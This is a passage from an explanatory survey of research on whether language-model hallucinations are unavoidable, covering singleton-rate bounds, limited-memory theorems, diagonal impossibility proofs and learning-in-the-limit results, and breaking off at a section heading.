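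Das and Srivastava also prove a minimum rate of false statements that holds with greater certainty. A model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, with no basis for choosing true ones. It errs either way, but the guaranteed rate can be tiny. In the same example, the guarantee holds with 99.9% probability, but the rate is only about one false statement in ten million. This shows that errors exist, but not that users would notice them.

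The proof also closes a gap in the earlier theory. Without an extra assumption about probabilities, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the training text grew, so it didn't rule out that enough text could eliminate errors. The new bound depends on how much probability the model gives to unseen statements, so more text helps only if it reduces that probability.

In this framework, a model can avoid errors completely only by repeating what its training text contains, which may include the sentence "I don't know". The proof assumes that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, so it applies to strangers' birthdays but not to reasoning from known facts. For example, a model can add two numbers correctly even if nobody has written out that sum before. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination even if the model continues to make statements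 that its training text doesn't contain.

### Experiments with singletons and deliberate miscalibration

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. (The published paper lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.) They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. In the first experiment, they trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Such a model can start with one film's record and switch to another's when both list the same co-star, producing a plausible but false record.

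As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted direction. The hallucination rate was only about half the singleton rate, which the bound allows because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between models and datasets, so the singleton rate alone does not reliably predict the hallucination rate.

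They then trained bigram models on 5,000 records and deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some records twice. Counting 312 records twice, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Doubling every record removed the effect because the proportions were unchanged.

Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned transformers on 10,000 invented biographies. In one test, 27.65% of the training examples were singletons. The researchers trained T5-Small normally for two thirds of the run, then showed it 5% of the examples ten times as often. Hallucinations fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy at completing a particular fact, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same as before the change. Without the extra repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but hallucinations stayed high.

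The 40% figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a chatbot. T5 has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, while most current chatbots use a single stack of layers, as GPT-2 does. In the two GPT-2 models that Miao and Kearns tested, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, and repeating them early reduced hallucinations by only 8–10%.

The experiment's measure of hallucinations has a further problem. The models wrote biographies without a prompt, so they could make fewer errors by writing more often about people they had learned well. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. A chatbot cannot choose its subject when a user asks about a particular person, and accuracy on such direct questions did not improve beyond normal training. The experiment shows that miscalibration can reduce false statements, but not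 that repetition helps a model answer users' questions.

Das and Srivastava ran a smaller test with 2,350 customer reviews and models that predict each word from one to six earlier words. The share of generated text that was absent from the training data closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges, one human and four language models, decided whether each text was a review, not whether it was true. The result is weak evidence about factual errors in large models.

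### Why the result stops at base models

Kalai and colleagues qualify their theorem by saying that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A lookup table that abstains on every question outside the table is an extreme exception, but a less restricted chatbot can also avoid errors. A chatbot that had learned the answers to 80% of birthday questions and output "I don't know" to the other 20% would make no false statements. Its δ would be 20% because it abstains on questions that the source would have answered, and this cancels a bound based on a singleton rate of 20%.

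This is why Kalai and colleagues write that models should be "poorly calibrated" after post-training. The phrase is confusing because the abstaining chatbot's confidence can still match its accuracy. It is poorly calibrated only in that it no longer gives dates as often as its source text does, which doesn't harm users.

Other kinds of post-training do harm. The chat models that Huang and colleagues tested were less calibrated than their base models and made far more confident errors. Post-training has to make the model less likely to invent an answer and more likely to decline. That depends on how well the model can distinguish questions it has learned to answer from those it has not, and on whether developers reward declining to answer, which many common tests give no credit for. If a chatbot could answer 80% of questions and recognised 90% of the ones it couldn't, it would still guess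 on 2% of all questions, and almost all of those guesses would be wrong. If it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered, its share of correct answers would fall from 80% to 72%.

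## Does limited memory cause confident errors even when every fact was in the training data?

A chatbot that declines every question it cannot answer also needs memory to recognise those questions. Guo and Li studied how much memory this takes in a closed world, where the training data contained every true fact and every other claim counts as false. This assumption removes the unseen facts that Kalai and colleagues' bound depends on, so a model with unlimited memory would make no errors. Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory must either accept some false claims or forget some facts. Under a common scoring rule, the best choice is to give some false claims the same confidence as facts.

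*Do You Remember?* (2026), a preprint about AI memory, also attributes hallucination to compression. It proposes that lossy compression discards information and decompression then fills the gaps. On this view, post-training and fact-checking treat only the symptoms. But a model that lacks information could output "I don't know" instead of a false statement. An explanation based on compression therefore also has to show why models fill the gaps with invented answers, and Guo and Li argue that earlier accounts did not.

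### How a Bloom filter saves space

In 1970 Burton Howard Bloom described a compact way to test whether an item is on a list. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. A few hash functions each turn an item's text into a seemingly random position in the row. For each item on the list, the program sets the bits at these positions to 1. To test an item, the program checks the bits at that item's positions. If any bit is 0, the item is not on the list. If they are all 1, the filter accepts it.

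Suppose the row has ten positions and there are two hash functions. Adding "Dante, Florence" sets positions 2 and 7, and adding "Einstein, Ulm" sets positions 4 and 9. If "Dante, Siena" hashes to positions 2 and 9, the filter accepts it too, because both are already set. A Bloom filter never rejects an item on the list, but it accepts some items that are not on it, and you can't tell from the bits which accepted items are on the list.

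Google's Chrome browser once used a Bloom filter to check web addresses against a list of malicious sites, and it ran a full check whenever the filter flagged a possible match. A model that answers from memory alone has no full list to check its answers against.

### The least memory that will do

Guo and Li treat a language model as a more general kind of filter. There are u plausible claims, and n of them, chosen at random, are facts. The memory gives every claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores among the facts and μ_N the distribution among the non-facts. If facts are very rare among plausible claims, the least memory that can produce these scores is about

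n · KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x))

If facts and non-facts get the same scores, the divergence is zero and the model needs no memory. The memory it needs increases as facts get scores that non-facts rarely get.

A catalogue of random score sheets shows where the formula comes from. Each sheet gives every claim a score drawn from μ_N, as if no claim were a fact. The chance that a sheet gives the n facts scores that look like draws from μ_K is about 2 to the power of −n·KL, so the catalogue needs about 2 to the power of n·KL sheets to contain one that does. The memory only has to store that sheet's number, which takes n·KL bits. Guo and Li prove that no other method needs less memory per fact once n is large.

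If the memory either accepts or rejects each claim, and it accepts every fact and a share ε of the non-facts, the only term left in the sum is 1 × log₂(1/ε). The memory therefore needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Halving ε takes one more bit per fact. An ordinary Bloom filter uses about 44% more than this minimum.

### One million facts in ten million bits

Suppose one million of 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) plausible claims are true. Recording exactly which ones takes about 21.5 bits per fact. If the memory has only 10 bits per fact and accepts every fact, it must also accept about one in 1,024 of the false claims, or about 1.07 billion. That is more than a thousand false claims for every true one.

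How serious these errors are depends on how people use the model. If a user picks a false claim at random and asks whether it is true, the model accepts it about 0.1% of the time. But if the model states claims drawn at random from those it accepts, more than 99.9% of its statements are false.

The memory can also forget some facts, meaning that it rejects them. If it forgets a share a of the facts, the cost per fact becomes

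(1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/ε) + a log₂(a/(1 − ε))

With 10 bits per fact, forgetting greatly reduces the number of false claims that the memory accepts:

| Facts forgotten | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07 billion |
| 10% | 346 million |
| 25% | 50 million |
| 56% | None |

The last row describes a plain list instead of using the formula. Ten million bits are enough to store about 440,000 of the facts exactly and reject everything else. Guo and Li write that a memory cannot avoid all false acceptance unless it rejects everything or has unlimited space. This is true only in the limit, as the number of plausible claims grows to infinity. When that number is finite, a memory can avoid false acceptance, though here it would lose more than half of the facts. So with simple acceptance and rejection, the theorem does not show that accepting false claims is better than forgetting true ones.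 The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Why log loss favours invention

The result changes when the model has to give the probability that a claim is a fact and developers score it by log loss. If the model gives probability x, the loss is −ln x when the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) when it is not. For a fact, a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, 1% gives 4.6, and zero gives an infinite loss. Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory is then to give every fact the same probability and to give each non-fact either zero or that same probability. The share of non-facts that get the same probability as the facts depends only on the memory, and is 2^−b with b bits per fact.

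If a limited memory gives facts a score of 99% and some non-facts an intermediate score of, say, 30%, it has already distinguished those non-facts from the facts, so it could lower their score to zero without using any more space. Only non-facts that it cannot distinguish from facts should keep a positive score, and they have to share the facts' score.

Forgetting some facts works badly because log loss is very high when a true claim gets a very low score. Suppose the memory has 10 bits per fact and the average loss on facts is 0.5. The best memory gives a score of 61% to every fact and to one non-fact in 1,024, and its average loss on non-facts is about 0.0009. A memory that forgets 10% of the facts can't give them a score of zero. It can't distinguish forgotten facts from the other claims it rejects, so it has to give every rejected claim about 0.7% to keep the average loss on facts at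 0.5. Its average loss on non-facts is then about ten times as high.

A score of 61% is hardly confident, and the theorem does not require the shared score to be high. The best score depends on how heavily training weights facts against non-facts. If w is the total weight on facts divided by the total weight on non-facts, and q is the share of non-facts that get the facts' score, the loss is lowest at

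x = w/(w + q)

With 10 bits per fact and equal total weight on facts and non-facts, x is 99.9%. If each of the 2⁴⁰ claims counts equally instead, non-facts far outweigh facts and x falls to about 0.09%, the share of accepted claims that are true. Limited memory explains why the model cannot distinguish some false claims from facts, but its confidence in them depends on the mix of claims in its training.

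### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first trained small two-layer transformers from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which served as the facts. The transformers had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Every training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. Guo and Li varied the weight on facts from a quarter to eight times the weight on non-facts.

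At every model size, whenever the facts' scores clustered at a high value, some non-facts scored just as high. For the losses they reached, the networks stored only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. Raising the weight on facts helped the networks recognise them, but sharply increased how often they accepted non-facts. When the weight was low, the scores of both facts and non-facts spread out, which Guo and Li attribute to the design of the network.

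These networks had very little memory for each fact. In one set of runs with equal weights, the minimum was about 1.6 bits per fact, and at that level the theory predicts that a third of all non-facts get the same score as the facts. The paper is also inconsistent about how rare the facts were. Its description of the data implies 26¹⁵ possible strings, which would make facts far rarer than the roughly 0.3% of claims reported in an appendix. The pattern held even when facts made up 30% of the claims, but the networks then stored 40–45% more information than the minimum.

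A second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion weights. The researchers froze those weights and trained adapters, small sets of 104,448 or 208,896 added weights, to recognise 10,000 facts each. In some runs the facts were random 13-digit numbers, and in others they were real ISBNs (book identification numbers) from the Open Library catalogue. To make false ISBNs, the researchers kept the first four digits of real ones, added eight random digits and calculated the correct check digit.

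In all twelve runs, the adapter stored 14–22% more information than the minimum. The ISBN runs were no closer to the minimum than the runs with random numbers, so pretraining sped up the training but did not noticeably reduce the memory needed. In one ISBN run the adapter stored about 3.4 bits per fact. Even an ideal memory of that size would have to give about 9% of the false ISBNs the same score as real ones.

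The experiments show that networks can come close to the theoretical limit and make the predicted kind of error. But Guo and Li trained the networks on labelled non-facts and had them score claims, whereas a chatbot learns mostly from unlabelled text and has to produce an answer. The ISBN experiment also tests the effect of structure only mildly, because the false numbers shared the most obvious regularities of the real ones.

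### Questions with exactly one answer

Because a person has only one birthday, a model that has learned it doesn't have to reject the other 364 dates one by one. It can store the right date in about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365) and use the name to find it. Computer scientists have designed compact data structures that work like this. They return the stored value for every name on the list and an arbitrary value for any other name, so the errors shift to questions about people who aren't on the list.

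With 10 bits per person, such a memory could get every learned birthday right and have about 1.5 bits left for recognising whether it has learned a name. It would mistake about 36% of strangers for people it had learned, and give each of them an invented date. The simpler filter accepts one false date in 1,024, so across 365 possible dates it also accepts an average of about 0.36 per stranger. Reducing the 36% to 1% would take about 15 bits per person. So when each question has one answer, a shortage of memory can leave the learned facts intact and cause errors only about strangers. The familiar-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do a similar kind of recognition, and this calculation shows why doing it reliably takes so much memory.

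Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study what happens when memory is too small even for the answers. (This Guo is a different researcher.) They consider N questions, each with K possible answers, and a model that has seen M of the answers and has B bits to store them. If the model must answer every question, its error rate across all N questions is at least

(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K)

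In the first term, δ(r) is the lowest error rate the model can achieve on answers it saw in training, with r bits of memory for each. It is zero if r is at least log₂ K. The second term covers guesses on questions whose answers the model never saw.

When a question has ten possible answers, storing the right one exactly takes 3.32 bits. Suppose a model has 160 bits of memory and there are 5,000 such questions. If it spreads the memory evenly over 50 answers, it gets at least 1.1% of those wrong. If it spreads the memory over 500 answers, it gets at least 65.3% of those wrong, but the lowest possible error rate on all 5,000 questions falls from 89.1% to 87.5%. More training data can therefore make a model less reliable about each fact it has seen while improving its overall score.

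This bound does not show that a model allowed to abstain must state falsehoods. Wang and colleagues assume that the model needs no memory to recognise which questions it has seen, so it could store 48 answers exactly and decline every other question. In practice, recognising those questions also takes memory, and Guo and Li calculate how much.

Wang and colleagues tested their account by training adapters on Qwen3-8B to link random names with random digits. With 8,192 facts, the error rate on facts from the training data was 70.4% for the smallest adapter, 38.2% for a medium one and 10.5% for the largest. With 28,672 facts, even the largest got 71.2% wrong. The models got about 90% wrong on names that weren't in the training data, as expected from guessing among ten digits.

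Lack of space probably doesn't fully explain these errors. The 28,672 digits amount to about 95,000 bits, and Guo and Li's larger adapter, on a model a quarter of the size, had more than twice as many weights as there are bits. Each fact appeared only about 20 times in training, far fewer than the 100 to 1,000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests of capacity. Wang and colleagues also warn that an adapter's size is only a rough proxy for its memory.

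In the same study, the error rate was 9.1% when about 820 independent facts determined the answers to 8,192 questions, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent. Much real knowledge is structured in this way. For example, the country a city is in determines which currency the city uses and which capital it is governed from. A theory of random facts therefore applies best to birthdays, ISBNs and case numbers, and overstates the memory a model needs for most other knowledge.

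### How much memory a model has for arbitrary facts

We can use the theorem to predict an error rate only if we know how many bits a model uses to store the facts in question. Storing the example's million facts exactly would take 21.5 million bits, about 0.15% of the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated for a model with 7 billion weights.

Guo and Li give two reasons the memory for arbitrary facts may still be small. Common training methods discourage pure memorisation. Arbitrary facts also compete for weights with grammar, reasoning and other regular patterns, which a network tends to learn first because they reduce the training loss more. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 fictional profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million weights, was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million weights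 invented almost all of those people's details.

The models in that experiment produced fluent, false profiles instead of abstaining, which Guo and Li count as support for their theory. That support is weak if nothing in the training rewarded abstention. The experiment also doesn't distinguish a lack of space from a lack of exposure, since more repetitions might have helped the same models. Nobody has measured how many bits a commercial chatbot uses for birthdays or court cases, so the theorem cannot yet predict how often one will invent them.

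### Abstention thresholds and outside memory

If some false claims have the same score as facts, no abstention threshold can separate them. Guo and Li show that this limit also applies to more elaborate checks, including several rounds of verification, as long as they use only the model's own memory. A stricter rule may accept fewer false claims, but it must then reject more facts or use more memory.

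In the example with ten million bits, a memory that forgot a tenth of the facts accepted two thirds fewer false claims. Raising the threshold alone cannot produce this result if the memory gives all facts and some false claims the same score. The model has to learn during training to give up some facts, so Guo and Li recommend putting more emphasis on rejecting false claims. They also expect more fine-tuning on arbitrary facts to help, because it makes the model use more of its memory for them.

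The limit does not apply to a system that can consult an outside source. An exact list of the million facts in the example would take up only about 2.7 megabytes. A program that checked each claim against the list would not need to store those facts in its weights, but it would still have to find the right entry and read it correctly.

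## Do the impossibility proofs show that errors can never be eliminated?

A model with unlimited memory and training text that covered every fact could escape both the bound based on missing facts and the limit on what its weights can store. Some researchers argue that even this model would have to make errors. Their proofs draw on computability theory, which studies what programs can calculate, and on learning theory, which studies what a program can infer from examples. People often cite these proofs when they call hallucinations inevitable. Whether the proofs support that claim depends on what counts as an error and what the system has to do.

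### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) contains the best-known proof. The proof uses a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f. A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, at least one of its answers differs from the answer f gives.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there were only three models and three yes-or-no questions:

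| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| The truth | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Model A is therefore wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The full proof does the same with endless lists of models and questions:

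f(s(i)) = Δ(h(i, s(i)))

Here s(i) is question number i, h(i, s(i)) is the answer that model number i gives to it, and Δ is a function that returns a different answer. The list has a separate row for each model at each stage of training, so more training only moves a model to another row, and f differs from that row too.

Xu and colleagues get infinitely many errors by making the true answer to question i differ from the answers of the first i models. The twentieth model is then wrong on question 20 and every question after it. The argument covers any list of models that a program could generate, which they say includes all current models. It also covers any single model, since one model is a list of one.

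But the proof constructs the truth after fixing the list of models. It shows that for every model there is some possible truth that the model gets wrong, not that every model gets the facts of our world wrong. In the small example, a fourth model that answered "no, no, yes" would make no errors. The full version also allows an error-free model, because a program can calculate f, and that program is always right when f is the truth. The theorem therefore rules out a training procedure that would succeed whatever the truth is.

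Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world, since their formal world is part of it. This does not follow, because their proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the model's, and real facts such as Kalai's birthday are not set that way.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, in which every possible model errs infinitely often when judged against the same set of correct answers. No program can compute that set, because such a program would itself be one of the models that err. There is no reason to think that the correct answers to questions about birthdays or book titles form such a set.

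The formal definition also treats abstention as an error. Because f gives the only correct answer to each question, a model that outputs "I don't know" hallucinates unless f gives the same reply. For example, one of the realistic tasks that Xu and colleagues list is to write out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, more than a quadrillion when n is 50, so no current model could finish the list, but it could avoid a false statement by declining. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, count "I don't know" as a valid answer to their example of an intractable question, which asks the model to decrypt a coded message.

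### Questions that no program can settle

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024), by Banerjee and colleagues, bases a similar conclusion on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and on problems that no program can solve in every case, such as the halting problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the argument as the claims that a model cannot verify its responses, because its training data is incomplete, and that it cannot reliably detect its own hallucinations, because that task is tied to the halting problem.

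Both steps concern a system that has to handle every case. Many individual cases are easy. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly stop. A model could answer the cases it can settle and decline the rest. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove. Neither "yes" nor "no" would be justified, but a model can correctly reply that the axioms do not settle the question.

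*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still presents the diagonal argument as a limit that no present architecture or scale can overcome. It describes undecidable questions as a dilemma in which refusing to answer reveals incompleteness and answering leads to hallucination. But refusing to answer does not produce a false statement.

Banerjee and colleagues also claim that every stage, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, but a non-zero probability can be too small to matter.

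### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Xu and colleagues expected the objection that a single error would be negligible, so they extended their proof to infinitely many errors. But even an infinite set of questions can have a very low total probability of being asked. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question i with probability 1/2ⁱ. The twentieth model, which is wrong on question 20 and all later ones, then errs about once in 524,000 questions. If people mostly asked the later questions, the same model would be wrong most of the time. The theorem allows both rates because it doesn't account for how often people ask each question.

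Suzuki and colleagues develop this point into a theorem of their own. They define the hallucination probability of a model h as

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F(S))

where S is a question drawn at random from those people ask, and F(S) is the set of acceptable answers to it. They prove that a training method exists that can bring this probability as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The method needs enough correct training examples, and their questions must follow the same distribution as the users' questions.

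The method is rote memorisation. The program stores each training question with its answer. It returns the stored answer when someone asks that question, and an empty reply otherwise. There are only finitely many questions up to any given length, and extremely long questions are rare, so a large enough sample will include nearly everything people ask. If there are k possible questions up to the chosen length, and longer ones make up at most half of the target error rate ε, it is enough to have

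m > (2k/ε) ln(k/ε)

examples. The error rate is then below ε with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For a million possible questions and a target of 1%, this means about 3.7 billion examples. If the questions could be any string of up to 20 letters and spaces, it means about 6 × 10³², while the pretraining text of Instella-MoE has about 7 × 10¹² tokens.

Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge, and they prove that no method can avoid this without further assumptions about language. They do not recommend training a chatbot this way. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument does not explain them. They compare the remaining errors to those in data compression, where engineers accept methods that fail with an arbitrarily small probability, but add that whether such errors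 are acceptable depends on the application.

The proof counts an empty reply as an error unless it is an acceptable answer. If we count it as abstention instead, the memorising program never states a falsehood, even with very little training data, because it only repeats correct answers. With more data it abstains less often, and the share of questions it cannot answer, called the missing mass, approaches zero as the sample grows. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, getting close to zero could take far more text than anyone has.

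### When the future differs from the training data

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, bases his argument on the possibility that a model will face questions different from those it was trained on. Xu, who is not one of the three researchers who gave the diagonal proof, rejects that proof as a description of real hallucinations, partly because it allows only one correct answer per question and treats "I don't know" as wrong. He also points out that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them and a model could in theory learn them all.

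He agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that errors can become rare when new questions resemble the training data. But he argues that an intelligent system has to deal with tasks nobody planned for, in a future that may not match the past. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that this will always continue, until the day it is slaughtered. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, so the examples alone cannot determine which will hold in new cases.

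Bowen Xu distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts its own training data, from false generalisation, where it draws wrong conclusions about new cases. More training can correct false memorisation, but he considers false generalisation inevitable. In his view, a second model trained to catch such errors would not remove them, because it would also have to generalise. He does not count outdated answers, such as naming Chang'an as the capital of China, as hallucinations.

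The argument shows that a system extending past patterns is not guaranteed to be right. It does not establish how often the system will be wrong, or that the system must state its predictions as facts. For example, a model asked where an unfamiliar poet with an Italian name was born could make a reasonable guess and mark it as one by answering that the poet was probably born in Italy.

Bowen Xu argues against blanket abstention. If a system has been told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, we would not want it to reply "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. But the correct answer, 2, follows logically from those two statements, so giving it carries none of the turkey's risk. A system could work out such consequences and still decline to give a stranger's birthday. Xu also writes that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know".

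### Generating from a language without identifying it

Other researchers ask whether a program can learn to produce only correct statements from correct examples alone. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe this as a game between an adversary and an algorithm. A "language" in the game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or, in later work, all true statements.

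The algorithm has a list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. At each step, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. It never learns whether its outputs were right, and it cannot abstain. The algorithm wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the secret language.

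Suppose the candidates are all the sequences of whole numbers that start somewhere and go up forever in equal steps. The adversary reveals 10 and then 16. The steps could be 1, 2, 3 or 6, but in every case the sequence also contains 22, 28 and 34, so the algorithm can output these numbers without working out which sequence the adversary chose.

Naming the sequence is much harder, and can be impossible if the list also includes sequences that extend forever in both directions. The adversary can reveal numbers that fit "everything from −1 up" until the algorithm guesses this, then reveal −2 and wait for the guess "everything from −2 up", and so on. The algorithm keeps changing its guess and never settles on the right answer, the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language from examples is impossible even for some simple families of languages,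 and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which families make identification possible.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their algorithm discards any candidate that lacks a revealed string, then looks for candidates that lie entirely inside every remaining one before them on the list. If the adversary has revealed 4 and 8, for example, the remaining candidates might be the positive whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, in that order. The algorithm generates from the multiples of 4 because they also belong to the other two sets.

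The secret language eventually joins this nested chain permanently, because the adversary's examples eliminate every earlier candidate that does not fully contain it. Once the algorithm has also searched far enough down the list to reach the secret language, it always generates from that language or from a smaller set inside it.

The guarantee allows any finite number of errors, even a billion, and without feedback the algorithm cannot tell when it has made its last one. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Charikar and Pabbaraju, notes that when the errors stop can depend on both the secret language and the order of the examples. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) cites their proof that an algorithm cannot avoid the dependence on order if it can only test whether particular strings belong to particular candidate languages.

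### The conflict between correctness and breadth

The algorithm can leave out most of the language as it moves to smaller and smaller sets. For example, if the adversary's secret sequence is the even numbers from 10 up, an algorithm that produces only 22, 28, 34 and so on covers only a third of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether an algorithm could avoid errors without this loss of breadth.

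Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, no training method achieves both consistency and breadth on most collections of languages. They draw the training examples at random and count anything outside the true language as a hallucination. A model is consistent if the probability that its possible outputs include anything false falls to zero as the training data grows. It has breadth if the probability that its possible outputs include every true string missing from the training data rises to one. A model with both properties would produce exactly the unseen part of the language. That comes close to identifying the language, and Gold and Angluin had shown that identification is rarely possible.

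Each property is easy to achieve alone. A model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates, and a model that can output any string has full breadth.

The conflict also depends on learning from true examples alone. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the training data also includes strings labelled as false, a model can achieve both consistency and breadth on every countable collection. They suggest that post-training, which can provide such feedback, may be crucial for reducing hallucinations without narrowing what a model can say. If the list of candidates is finite, true examples alone are enough in the long run, because an algorithm can eventually identify the right candidate.

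Later work replaced full breadth, a very demanding standard, with a measure of how much of the language an algorithm covers. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei put the true strings in a fixed order and ask what share of the first n strings the algorithm eventually outputs, as n grows. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report that Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm guarantees a share of at least one half for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it must not repeat the adversary's examples. So an algorithm can stop making errors and still cover a large part of the language.

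Panigrahi and colleagues study collections that are uncountable, meaning too large to number, where Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee no longer applies. They allow infinitely many errors and measure the share of steps on which the output is wrong:

error rate = lim sup (wrong outputs in the first t steps)/t

The lim sup is the highest level to which this share keeps returning as t grows. For every rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but cannot guarantee a lower one. On one collection, for instance, an algorithm can achieve 10% but not 9%. On another, an adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

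An algorithm could lower its error rate by repeating one correct string, so they also study a version that forbids repetition and find that the minimum error rates remain. They also combine the two limits. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, they construct a collection on which no algorithm can guarantee a lower error rate, and none can guarantee more breadth, however many errors it makes.

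These theorems establish that such collections exist, not that human knowledge is one of them. But arbitrary facts can produce an uncountable collection. For example, if each person on an endless list could have any of 365 birthdays, the possible ways to assign those birthdays are uncountable. The revealed birthdays give no information about the others, so whenever the algorithm guesses someone's date, the adversary can later reveal a different one. In reality, only finitely many people exist, and nobody chooses their birthdays to defeat a model. A model still can't infer birthdays missing from its training text from the ones it has seen, but the bound based on the singleton rate already covers that problem. In practice, whether the unseen facts follow from the known ones matters more than whether the collection is countable.

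### What a lookup table can avoid

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions from a stored table or with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". With enough memory, the calculator can correctly answer infinitely many sums that are not in the table, so an unlimited range of questions does not make errors unavoidable.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they restrict their practical conclusion to "useful" models, which must eventually answer at least one question outside their training data. The table with a calculator meets this very low requirement. The conclusion is also weak, since it establishes only that the answer will be false in some formal world. The calculator's answer to 3 + 8 is false in a world where the sum is not 11, but that is no reason to distrust it in ours.

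Kalavasis and colleagues require far more breadth, and the table does not meet that requirement. A single user doesn't need a system that could state every unseen truth. Someone who asks where Dante was born wants one correct answer. But a company that promised correct answers to every question from every user would need something close to full breadth, and the theorem is a good reason to doubt that training on true text alone could achieve it.

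The open-world argument affects the table differently. The symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8 will not change, but an entry for the current prime minister of Japan could become false overnight, as could a fact in a model's weights. A developer can reduce the problem by dating the answers, because a correct statement about who held the office in June 2025 stays correct.

A developer could keep adding verified answers to the table, and none of these proofs shows a size at which the table would have to start giving false answers. Getting a language model to behave like such a table is harder, because the model has to estimate from its weights whether it has learned the answer.

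## Do errors multiply as an answer gets longer?

A lookup table returns a stored answer all at once. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and cannot delete a token it has already produced. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this alone makes long answers unreliable. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text off every path to a correct answer. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

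P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At 500 tokens, less than a page of text, even a small e does a lot of damage:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

LeCun concluded that training can reduce e but cannot remove the problem, and that the remedy is a model that does not generate text token by token. He was still calling token-by-token models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

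*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the length at which a model succeeds half the time about ten times as long. That length is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), or about 69 tokens when e is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%.

### What the formula assumes

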